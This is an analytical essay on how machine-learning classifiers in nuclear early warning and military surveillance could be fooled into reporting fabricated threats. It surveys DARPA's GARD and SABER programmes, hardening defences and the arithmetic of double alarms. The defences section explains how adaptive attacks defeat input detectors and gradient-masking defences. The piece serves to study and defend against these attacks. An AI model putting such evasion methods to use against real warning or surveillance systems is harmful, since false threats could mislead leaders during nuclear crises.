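As far as public sources show, the software that identifies missile launches still follows rules engineers wrote, not patterns a neural network learned from data. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems that use rules to identify a ballistic missile's launch and path, then send the result to human operators to check. Evasion attacks on trained models are therefore mainly a danger for future warning systems. But armed forces already use trained models in conventional surveillance, and a false threat reported there can affect what leaders believe about a nuclear attack.

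### What is in use and what is planned

Real warning rules are secret, but a simple one might report a launch if a heat source is bright enough, stays bright for long enough and moves like a rocket. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that rule-based systems have been used in nuclear operations for decades. Such systems work well in predictable settings and often badly in new ones. They can raise false alarms without any attacker, but an attacker trying to fool the simple rule above would have to produce the brightness and the movement, which amounts to building a decoy. A faint pattern like the one that made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon would have almost no effect on that rule.

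Among newer systems, Mishra and Reiner single out NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture so that operators can assess threats faster. Their source is a press article from March 2021. Combining data does not require deciding that an object is a missile, and they do not say whether a trained model makes that decision. They also write that computer vision monitors mobile launchers and nuclear submarines, but the only source they cite for this nuclear use is an article on open-source tools for tracking submarines, which is weak evidence about what military warning centres use.

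The United States is replacing much of its warning equipment. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes FORGE, a new ground system for the next generation of infrared warning satellites. FORGE aims partly to improve data fusion, which could use trained models but doesn't have to. Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump announced in May 2025, would add sensors and interceptors in space. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has yet demonstrated what Golden Dome can do.

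Official statements of intent are broader than these programmes. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to bring it into "the nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Cotton's statement, which Shanahan quotes in part, looks like evidence of that intention, although Cotton named no system and gave no date.

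The Pentagon's progress on nuclear uses of AI seems slow. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continued, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

The use of a trained classifier to decide whether a heat signal is a missile thus remains conjecture. Saltini writes that such tools could vet possible launches before anyone informs the country's leaders, and perhaps tell different types of attack apart. There is even less evidence about other countries. She notes that Russian official documents do not clearly specify where Russia wants to use AI. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, discusses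 Russian and Chinese nuclear policy but identifies no trained classifier in either country's warning system. Both countries would keep such a classifier secret, so its absence from the paper is only weak evidence that they have none.

### Fooling a launch classifier directly

If a state did adopt such a classifier, an attacker could try to make it report a launch that never happened. In the master's thesis *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, US Navy lieutenant Falcone (2019) warns that adversarial examples could create false missile tracks and trigger an alert of imminent attack. Falcone adds that the attacker would not need access to the model or its data. Some laboratory attacks do work without that access by using a substitute model, but few outsiders would know enough about a warning satellite to build a good substitute. Falcone did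 not test an attack on such a satellite.

The attacker also needs a way to change what the classifier receives. One way is to break into the network and alter the satellite's readings before they reach the classifier. Checking against sensor data exposed the false display in 1979, but altered readings might pass that check. The other way is to create a heat source that the satellite can see, which doesn't require a break-in but does require a great deal of energy in the right place.

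Timing helps the attacker in one respect, because a false launch has to remain convincing only until leaders decide how to respond. They may decide before ground radars could detect even a real missile.

The danger of a fooled classifier depends on its place in the system. Falcone suggests using one to recognise false alarms. If the old rules still have to report a launch first and the classifier can only reject their reports, an attacker can't cause a false alarm by fooling the classifier alone. But the classifier might wrongly reject a real launch. Designers who fear that error could let either the rules or the classifier raise an alarm, and an attacker would then need to fool only one of them. These two designs follow the "both" and "either" rules described for the camera and the laser scanner, but here the two programs may read the same sensor.

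### False threats from conventional surveillance

An attacker may not need to target the warning system directly. Shanahan counts over 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and many more conventional sensors and networks feed into them. His examples of AI that could influence nuclear decisions include the computer vision models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped the assessment they receive. Saltini quotes Cotton's call for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes".

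Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, which SIPRI calls entanglement. US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and their warnings can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. An image classifier that reports Iskanders moving into firing positions is therefore reporting a possible nuclear threat, even if its designers built it to help an army find conventional targets.

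In a crisis, such a classifier could label a dozen harmless objects as mobile missile launchers that have left their base. This would not set off a missile alarm, but analysts might tell their leaders that the other side may be preparing to strike. If a warning satellite mistook sunlight on cloud for a launch the next day, officers who would normally doubt the alarm might believe it because they already half expected an attack.

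The state that set out the objects may have wanted to make its forces look stronger or to draw attention away from its real launchers, not to cause a nuclear alarm. Armies have long used decoys for such purposes, which gives the indirect route a more ordinary motive than deliberately faking a nuclear attack.

The two routes make different demands:

| | Through a launch classifier | Through conventional surveillance |
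|---|---|---|
| Access | The satellite's data, or a heat source visible from space | A scene that drones or imaging satellites observe |
| Knowledge | How a secret model responds to infrared data, or recordings good enough to imitate it | How an image classifier responds; public aerial images make it easier to imitate |
| Timing | Minutes: the false launch must hold until leaders decide | Hours to weeks: analysts must still believe the report when the alarm comes |
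| Main obstacle | Other sensors that watch for the same missile | Analysts who have time to look again |

An attacker could more easily get the access and knowledge needed to fool surveillance systems than early-warning systems. Fooling them is still difficult, since RAND's patches stopped working above 100 feet. A decoy would avoid that problem and could also deceive the analysts. This indirect attack is also already possible, because the Pentagon is adopting AI for intelligence analysis before nuclear warning.

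### What two alarms are worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a second sensor helps, and when it stops helping. Two sensors classify events such as fires, reflections and test launches. One event in 10 million is an attack. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm for one harmless event in 100,000. The table applies these rates to 10 billion events, of which 1,000 are attacks, an unrealistically high number chosen to make the counting easier.

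| What the sensors report | Attacks | Other events | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sensor gives an alarm | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| The first gives an alarm, the second does not | 10 | 99,999 | 0.01% |
| Both give an alarm | 980 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Both give an alarm, and an adversary has fabricated 1,000 events | 980 | 1,001 | about 50% |

One alarm is very weak evidence of an attack, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. A second alarm makes an attack almost certain if the sensors err independently, because both would then give a false alarm for only one event in 10 billion. In the last row, an adversary produces events that fool both sensors as often as real attacks occur, so two alarms indicate a real attack only about half the time.

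The general formula is

P(attack, given two alarms) = *p* · *d*² / (*p* · *d*² + (1 − *p*) · *f*² + *q*),

where *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* is the share of attacks that each sensor detects, *f* is each sensor's false-alarm rate, and *q* is the share of events that an adversary has fabricated to fool both. With these numbers, natural coincidences are so rare that the answer depends almost entirely on how *q* compares with *p*. If there is one fabrication for every ten attacks, two alarms mean a 91% chance of attack. If there are ten fabrications for every attack, they mean 9%.

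A better classifier doesn't change this if the adversary's fabrications still fool both sensors. If engineers cut each sensor's false-alarm rate by 90%, the chance of an attack given a single alarm rises from 1% to 9%, but the chance given two alarms stays at about 50%. Falcone argues that people on watch examine alarms less closely when most of them are false, so fewer false alarms would make them more vigilant. It could also make them more inclined to believe the alarms that remain, including a fabricated one.

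Even without an adversary, alarms from two sensors can be weak evidence of a real threat. Suppose that whenever the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second does the same 1% of the time. Even this small overlap produces 1,000 shared false alarms in 10 billion events, so when both sensors give an alarm, the chance that the threat is real is again about 50%. Classifiers trained on similar data could easily share that many errors.

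A false report from conventional surveillance can also make leaders overestimate the chance of attack when an alarm sounds. In this example, suppose that reports of launchers on the move convince leaders that an attack is a thousand times more likely than usual, or one event in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, they would take a single alarm to mean a 91% chance of attack. If the launchers do not exist, the real chance after the alarm is still 1%.

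A third sensor helps if it measures something that the adversary cannot fake. It would then reject nearly all of the 1,000 fabrications, and an attack would again be almost certain if all three sensors raised an alarm. But the system would miss 3% of attacks instead of 2%. If the fabrication also fools the third sensor, adding it does not help.

### Why testing cannot supply the missing rate

Engineers can measure how often a single sensor gives false alarms. If it gives none in *n* independent trials with harmless events, they can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they need 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm, which takes about three and a half days at one event per second.

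Measuring how often both sensors raise a false alarm together is much harder. To show directly that this happens less than once in 10 billion events, the engineers would need 30 billion events without a shared false alarm, which would take about 950 years at the same speed. In practice, they would have to multiply the two sensors' separate false alarm rates, which assumes that the errors are independent. The example's 99.9% figure depends on that assumption.

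No amount of ordinary data can show how often an adversary will make the system report a fabricated launch. That rate is the frequency of attempts multiplied by the fraction that succeed. Red teams can estimate the success rate for the methods they think of, though a real adversary may find a better one. The frequency of attempts depends on the adversary's decisions, and an adversary with a working method has good reason not to use it until it matters. A long record without fabricated launches is therefore little evidence about what will happen in the next crisis.

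The rate of real attacks is just as uncertain. Nobody has ever carried out a large nuclear attack, so the example's figure of one in 10 million could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction. The chance that a double alarm is real depends on the ratio of attacks to fabrications. Testing can't measure the rate of either, so people have to estimate both from what they know about the adversary and the political situation.

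The lack of real attacks is also a problem for training. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, conclude that AI in warning systems would need synthetic data, or artificial examples of events that have not happened. One interviewee urged great care in creating and checking such data. If all the attacks in a training set come from a simulator and all the harmless scenes come from real satellites, a classifier could learn to recognise the simulator and still do very well in a test with more simulated attacks. The networks that identified military vehicles by the ground they stood on had learned a similar shortcut.

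Synthetic data could include fabricated launches, but its makers would have to choose how many. If they included as many fabrications as attacks, a classifier could learn to assign a convincing launch a 0.5 probability of being real, which would only reflect the ratio they chose.

Falcone expects designers of AI for nuclear decisions to resort to wargames for training data. In one analysis he cites, players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 strategic games, whereas no president has used them in the crises since 1945. A system trained on these games might start with too high an estimate of how readily leaders use nuclear weapons. It would then overrate every alarm, much as leaders would after a false report that launchers were moving.

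### Faster analysis or more caution

The argument for AI in nuclear warning is strongest where people have too much data and too little time. Shaw and colleagues report that their interviewees often expected more sensors and better data fusion to reduce false warnings. Cotton argues that machine learning would speed up the analysis while people keep the authority to decide. Horowitz and colleagues also think that automation could give leaders more time in a crisis if armed forces use it properly.

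If software identifies a launch two minutes sooner, leaders can use that time to wait for radar confirmation, or their advisers may expect a decision two minutes earlier. SIPRI fears that military AI will shorten the time for decisions in this way and make errors more likely. Faster software also can't speed up or replace radar confirmation, which takes longest to arrive because the missile must first come over the radar's horizon.

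Saltini is more sceptical. She considers current deep-learning models unfit for high-stakes nuclear uses because they are unreliable, hard to understand, vulnerable to cyber attack and not reliably aligned with human values. The concern about values applies more to language models that advise leaders than to a launch classifier. Opacity is a serious problem for a classifier, because an officer with a few minutes to judge an alarm has no time to work out why the model raised it. Saltini adds that nobody can yet make a large, complex model understandable without losing some of its performance.

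She still thinks AI could help with narrow tasks where people supervise it and other systems do the same job, provided that a failure of the AI can never have catastrophic consequences. An image model used in early warning would not meet that condition if its output went unchecked, but it might if its developers had dealt with most of its errors and weaknesses and it was only one check among several. The invented example suggests that at least one of the other checks must also be one that whoever fooled the model could not manipulate.

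Shaw and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind, in which several distinct models vote on a warning. Voting can remove errors that only one model makes. It helps much less against an attack that transfers between models, as with the twelve digit-recognition networks. Models that use different sensors and training data should do better, but if all the models read the same satellite image, a good decoy can still fool all of them.

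Hays assumes that AI will enter NC3 and is more concerned with how. He wants it to make the system more resilient while people keep meaningful control, and he thinks it brings the greatest opportunities and challenges of modernisation. He also warns that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems creates new weaknesses, citing Herbert Lin's book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021). This warning applies even to a system without a trained model. If a state later adds a classifier, the same weaknesses could give an attacker access to the classifier's input data.

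US law so far barely addresses this danger. Hays quotes a policy statement in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of weapons systems, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the rule that people must act to carry out a president's decision. None of them concerns the accuracy of a warning, so a president could order a launch because of a fabricated attack with all three intact.

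In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought it unlikely that cautious government bureaucracies would be among the first to use machine learning for nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp's comments to War on the Rocks seven years later are consistent with that forecast. But Horowitz and colleagues also expected states to accept more risk if they feared losing their ability to retaliate. Such a state might adopt an unproven classifier because it believed it could not risk missing a launch. It would probably set a low detection threshold, which would make false alarms more likely and threats easier to fabricate. Mishra and Reiner still consider reliable resistance to adversarial attack an unsolved technical problem, though they expect progress within four or five years.

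The consequences of a false alarm also depend on a state's nuclear policy. According to SIPRI, the United States and Russia keep deployed forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning. France has no such policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to respond. A state that does not plan to launch on warning can wait for its radars to confirm or refute the attack. Waiting protects it against false alarms caused by fabricated launches, faulty chips or sunlight, even if no one knows how often an adversary will try to deceive the sensors.

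## DARPA's GARD and SABER: hardening and testing the model

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two large programmes on adversarial attacks. GARD aimed to build models that resist them, and SABER, which began in 2025, is meant to test how well the attacks work on military vehicles in the field. Neither programme deals with nuclear warning, but engineers protecting a launch classifier would probably start with the defences GARD studied, and they would need tests like those planned for SABER.

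### What GARD produced

DARPA (2019) justified its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme by arguing that existing defences protected models only against specific attacks that their designers had chosen in advance. According to the programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, the agency wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on scenarios instead of simple scores.

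GARD's public products are mostly testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a platform that runs a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD extended. APRICOT is a data set for studying printed patches. It is useful for research on false threats because its makers designed the patches to make detectors report particular objects.

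The fourth product is a set of "test dummies" from Google, defences that researchers already know are broken, on which others can practise finding faults. DARPA says developers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that it failed when an attack changed slightly.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. He gave no success rates. His example of an attack was a sticker that makes a model miss a tank or mistake it for a school bus, both of which are false negatives.

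NIST (2025) considers adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification the most promising kinds of defence. The first two reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Formal verification, which tries to prove from a network's parameters that its output cannot change, requires a lot of computation.

### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the parameters *θ* that make the average cost *J* as low as possible. Adversarial training, which NIST credits to Goodfellow and later Madry and their colleagues, looks for the parameters that make the cost low even after an attacker has altered each input:

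min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], where no value in *δ* exceeds *ε* in size.

The inner part, "max over *δ*", is the attacker's problem, and the outer part is the designer's. In practice, training alternates between the two:

1. The program takes a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. It keeps *θ* fixed and runs an iterated gradient attack on each input, looking for the change within *ε* that raises the cost most.
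3. It keeps the correct labels and adjusts *θ* to lower the cost on the altered inputs.
4. It takes the next batch and attacks the adjusted model.

If each attack takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. The search in step 2 may also miss the worst change, so the finished model isn't guaranteed to resist it. Training against one kind of change may not protect the model against another. Peng and colleagues hardened two radar networks against different attacks, and each network failed against the attack used to train the other.

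An invented example shows why hardening lowers accuracy. A launch classifier can rely on one strong measurement, which equals +1 or −1 and gives the right answer 95% of the time, or it can average 10,000 faint measurements. Each faint measurement has a mean of +0.03 for a launch and −0.03 for a harmless scene, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average almost always has the right sign. The attacker can change every measurement by 0.06.

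| The classifier relies on | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 faint measurements | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| One strong measurement | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the faint measurements, because they give fewer errors on unaltered data. The attacker's change of 0.06 can move the average of those measurements from −0.03 to +0.03, but it cannot move the strong measurement from −1 to +1. Adversarial training therefore produces a model that relies on the strong measurement.

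That choice may be wrong for a warning system. Among 100,000 harmless scenes, the faint measurements would cause about 135 false alarms and the strong one 5,000, so hardening would make false alarms about 37 times as common when nobody attacks. Real losses can be much smaller. The radar network that Peng and colleagues hardened lost 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

### How well hardened models score

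RobustBench is a public ranking of image models that researchers have hardened. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, explains that the ranking uses AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, so that developers do not choose the attacks on their own models. In the CIFAR-10 ranking, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about four and a half times the change in the panda photograph, and it succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories, uses the same limit.

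The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench labels 75.22% of ordinary images correctly and 42.66% of attacked ones. It dates from 2023, and its developers trained it on 50 million additional synthetic images. By 2016, a smaller network of the same family had reached about 81% on ordinary images with ordinary training, so making the newer model resistant to attack lowered its accuracy on those images by at least six points, despite the extra data.

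The robust score gives only an upper limit on how often an attacker could create a false threat. If the known attacks can't force any error on 42.66% of the images, they can't force a chosen label on them either. An attacker who wants one particular label would therefore succeed on at most about 57% of the images, and probably on far fewer, since most of the errors counted in the ranking will be other labels. RobustBench's main figures do not include the success rate for a chosen label.

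A model's measured robust accuracy can also fall when someone tries a better attack. In a small demonstration in RobustBench's documentation, a model scores 58% against a common gradient attack and 54% against a stronger one. The second-ranked CIFAR-100 model would be first on its AutoAttack score of 44.78%, but an attack adapted to an unusual component of the model lowered its score to 42.25%.

### A guarantee with a radius

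Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee in place of a robustness score that may fall. The classifier labels many copies of the same input, each with different random noise, and the system reports the most common label. A small change to the input barely alters the overall distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the labels.

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*₂ the probability of the next most common. The reported label cannot change as long as the total size of the attacker's change is below

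*R* = (*σ* / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The guarantee holds for every attack below that size, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Take noise of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and a scene that 99% of the noisy copies label "harmless" and 1% label "launch". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

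*R* = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. A change of total size 1.16, spread evenly over all of them, moves each by 1.16 / √150,528 = 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness level out of 255. If an attacker concentrates the change, the guarantee doesn't cover even one pixel turning from black to white, because that change has a size of √3, or about 1.73.

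The radius grows slowly as more of the copies agree. With 99.9% of them labelled "harmless", it reaches 1.55. The system has to estimate these probabilities by classifying many copies. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, the designers could be 99.9% confident of a radius of about 1.9. At 1,000 copies per second, that check would take 100 seconds, which is a long time when a missile may arrive within minutes. Larger noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides what the classifier has to recognise. NIST notes that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs.

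A more basic limit for launch detection is that a large certified radius can hide real launches. In an infrared image with one brightness value per pixel, a launch that turns a single pixel from black to white changes the image by a total of 1. If the model labels the empty scene "harmless" with a certified radius of 1.16, it is guaranteed to label the image with the launch "harmless" too. A better model can't avoid this. Designers have to keep the radius around harmless scenes smaller than the change made by the weakest launch they want to detect, so the guarantee can't cover an attacker who can add as much heat as a launch.

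### Guarantees against patches

A printed patch changes a small share of an image's pixels by a large amount. Suppose it covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and changes each of the 7,500 colour values there by half the full range. The total size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500 ≈ 43, about 37 times the radius in the example, so smoothing with noise gives no guarantee against the patch.

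Certified patch defences assume a limit on the area an attacker can change, rather than on how much each pixel can change. In one common design, a classifier labels narrow vertical strips of the picture separately, and the most common label becomes the final answer. The patch can contain any pattern, but it can influence only the strips it touches.

The system can label 224 overlapping strips of an image 224 pixels wide. Each strip is 19 pixels wide and starts one pixel after the last, and strips that reach the right edge continue at the left. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. At worst, it turns 50 votes for "harmless" into 50 votes for "launcher", which changes the margin between them by 100. A scene with 170 votes for "harmless" and 54 for "launcher" is safe because the worst patch leaves "harmless" ahead by 120 to 104, but if the votes start at 160 to 64,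 "launcher" could win by 114 to 110.

The guarantee assumes a maximum patch size and, in this version, a single patch. It also works badly for small targets. A real launcher 20 pixels wide appears in only 38 strips, so it could never win a vote over the whole picture. The designers could let 38 votes for "launcher" raise an alert, but a patch of the same width can also influence 38 strips. Cropping the picture more closely around a suspected launcher helps the vote, but a patch of the same width would take up just as much of the cropped image.

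This kind of defence therefore works best when the object is much larger than any patch the attacker could place. A life-size picture of a launcher is a decoy, and a classifier that ignored it would also have to ignore some real launchers.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and checks its inputs for signs of tampering. A second model may check for statistical traces of an attack, or the system may classify the image before and after filtering it and reject it if the two labels differ. This works well against an attacker who doesn't know about the check. Median filtering, for instance, defeated many of the pixel attacks on radar images.

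An attacker who does know about it can include the check in the calculation. Let *D* be a score that rises as an input looks more suspicious. Instead of lowering only the cost of the wanted label *t*, the attacker now looks for the change that minimises

*J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *t*) + *λ* · *D*(*x* + *δ*),

where *λ* sets how much weight to give to passing the check. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods, and that later work found it as difficult to detect adversarial examples as to build a model that resists them.

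Some other defences seemed strong only because they hid the gradient. Suppose a system rounds each brightness value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. Rounding usually removes a tiny change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary gradient attack can't use it to find a direction. But the classifier behind the rounding step is still just as vulnerable. The attacker can apply the rounding when computing the model's answer and leave it out when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it shows how to change the image. The second-ranked CIFAR-100 model lost its lead under an attack of this kind.

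NIST also cites Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 defences with attacks designed for each one. They recommend that researchers test any defence they propose with attacks designed to defeat it. Testing with known attacks is not enough, because the defence may stop them in a way that a new attack can get around.

Rejecting suspicious alerts can also make a warning system miss more real launches. In the invented satellite example, the system missed 5 launches out of 100 at a threshold of 0.90. Suppose a second model discards any alert that looks manipulated, and wrongly discards 2% of the alerts from real launches. The system then misses about 7 out of 100. But the second model can learn only from past launches and tests, and a new missile or an attack in unusual weather might look suspicious because it is unfamiliar. If the model discards 20% of the alerts from real launches in a war,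 the system misses 24 out of 100.

An enemy could also cause such mistakes on purpose by making a real launch look like a manipulated image. Designers can avoid discarding any alerts by passing suspicious ones to a person, but that person then has to decide in the time available whether each alert is real. Physical plausibility checks and second sensors help because an attacker must falsify a measurement of the physical world as well as pass a statistical test on the image, although the attacks on driverless cars got past some of these defenses too.

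### From the laboratory to the field

SABER stands for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness and appears unrelated to the attack on car cameras of the same name. DARPA explains on its programme page, *SABER*, that it is running the programme because adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to military systems remain largely unknown. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA adds that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's internals.

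Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, also thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists the surroundings, the sensors and the data links as other places where an enemy could interfere. SABER's red team, a group that plays the enemy, will therefore combine physical objects, adversarial examples, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. An attack counts only if it makes the AI fail, so a jammer that merely cuts a radio link is outside the programme.

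In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to possible contractors, Bastian (2025) sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to stop a driverless ground vehicle from crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail in a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise has four experiments, so the team can improve its attacks between them. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much access matters, and must consider several sensors.

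The plan scores the red team by

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*).

Here *R* is the team's effectiveness, not a radius. *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h and slows to 10 km/h under attack has a *P* of 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to 1. DARPA wants *R* to rise by 20% between the first and third experiments.

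This score is awkward for studying false threats because it combines an attack's damage with its preparation time. With equal weights and *P*, *T* and *C* all at 0.8, *R* is 1.25. If the attack becomes more damaging and *P* falls to 0.5, *R* rises to 1.43. An attack that does no more damage but takes less time to prepare can raise *R* by the same amount, so readers would need the separate numbers.

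Average speed doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error either. The vehicle slows down when it brakes for a false obstacle, but also when the red team blinds its camera. An attack that hides a ditch may not slow the vehicle until it falls in. The presentation includes a sketch of an infrared target-recognition system facing a decoy and camouflage, but it labels the attacks "notional" and lists no separate counts of false and missed targets.

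Contracts followed in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the official notice of a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, dated 1 February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

No SABER results appear to be public. If the 24-month schedule began with the BAE award, the first exercise would run from about June 2026 to early 2027, so even its early experiments would be recent. Bastian's presentation also shows parts of the programme as classified, and results on working military vehicles may remain classified. So far, SABER is evidence only that DARPA considers it an open question whether such attacks succeed in the field.

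Bastian told SIGNAL Media that companies were concentrating on testing language models rather than the older kind of machine learning that battlefield systems use. NIST's draft of a new taxonomy (2026) also focuses on newer systems, specifically AI agents. Buyers of warning classifiers may therefore have to pay for suitable tests themselves.

### What a sound test reports

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD (2026)*, a white paper on military software, points out that testing a model only under normal conditions gives no evidence of how it behaves when an enemy is present. It recommends software that automatically searches simulations for situations where a system fails, since this costs much less than finding them in the field. But it lists jamming, spoofing and sensor loss as next steps for such tools.

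A useful test report must specify what the attacker knew, where the attack took place, and which error it caused. The figures below are invented results for a detector that looks for missile launchers from the air. The testers made 200 attempts of each kind, with a separate flight for each outdoor attempt.

| Attacker's knowledge | Attack made in | False launcher reported | Real launcher missed |
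|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 1 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| Neither the model nor its defence | Outdoor scene | 3 of 200 | 22 of 200 |
| The model, but not its defence | Outdoor scene | 9 of 200 | 41 of 200 |
| The model and its defence | Outdoor scene | 37 of 200 | 58 of 200 |
| The model and its defence | Stored images | 148 of 200 | 171 of 200 |

Developers who tested only known attacks would have stopped at the third row and reported that attacks produced false launchers in 4.5% of attempts. An adaptive attack raises this to 18.5%. The last row, which would be alarming on its own, applies only to an intruder who can alter stored data. A single figure for the fourth row, "the attacks succeeded in 24% of attempts", would not show that launchers were easier to hide than to fabricate. Another detector with the same total might make launchers easier to fabricate than to hide, which would be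 much worse for a system that warns of nuclear attack.

The report should also list the failed attempts and give the distances, angles, weather and light, so that readers can judge whether an attack worked in general or only from one favorable position. It should count flights rather than video frames, because frames from the same flight are not independent. Even if 200 separate flights produced no false launchers, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% under the same conditions.

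## Human review of machine warnings: exercises, incidents and rules

A hardened classifier will still accept some fabricated threats, and armed forces rely on people to catch them. An officer who must confirm an alarm before anyone acts on it works like a second sensor under the "both" rule, and helps only if the officer has information that the classifier lacks. Petrov, for example, knew that five missiles made little sense as a first strike. An officer who sees just a label and a score can only decide how much to trust the machine.

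### Advisers in a fictional crisis

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US research group, ran a tabletop exercise on this question as part of a project for the State Department. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, in which players acted as national security advisers to a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The designers added AI to nuclear command in stages. They started with separate uses, then combined the data from those uses, fed the combined data to a program that advised on decisions, and finally gave that program a role in targeting. Extra rounds covered a rival that tried to match the players' AI and an attack on the advisory program.

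The players trusted advice from human sources more than advice from machines. Some explained that leaders already know how to discount a human intelligence report but aren't used to doing so with an algorithm's output. A human source can also give reasons. The players often asked how they could be sure that nobody had poisoned the data, and some wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces. Several others warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence too.

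Policy specialists and AI researchers doubted the AI systems in the game for different reasons. The researchers questioned whether the systems were realistic. The policy specialists could not judge that, and distrusted systems they found hard to understand. The two groups also meant different things by "explainable". The researchers meant that technical methods could trace how the model reached its output, while the policy specialists often meant that an expert could describe the reasoning to them.

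The exercise is weak evidence about how officers would treat a real alarm. The team did not measure how much more the players trusted human sources, and recommends studying this further. It also thinks the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers who took part, because they knew which questions to ask. One round was about attacks on the AI, which would tend to make players suspicious.

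### A launch decision in 105 seconds

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, suggest the opposite. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this bias as persisting despite contradictory evidence.

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. Each of them read descriptions of five crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 early-warning indicators for each crisis. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also read a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao controlled its content.

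After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

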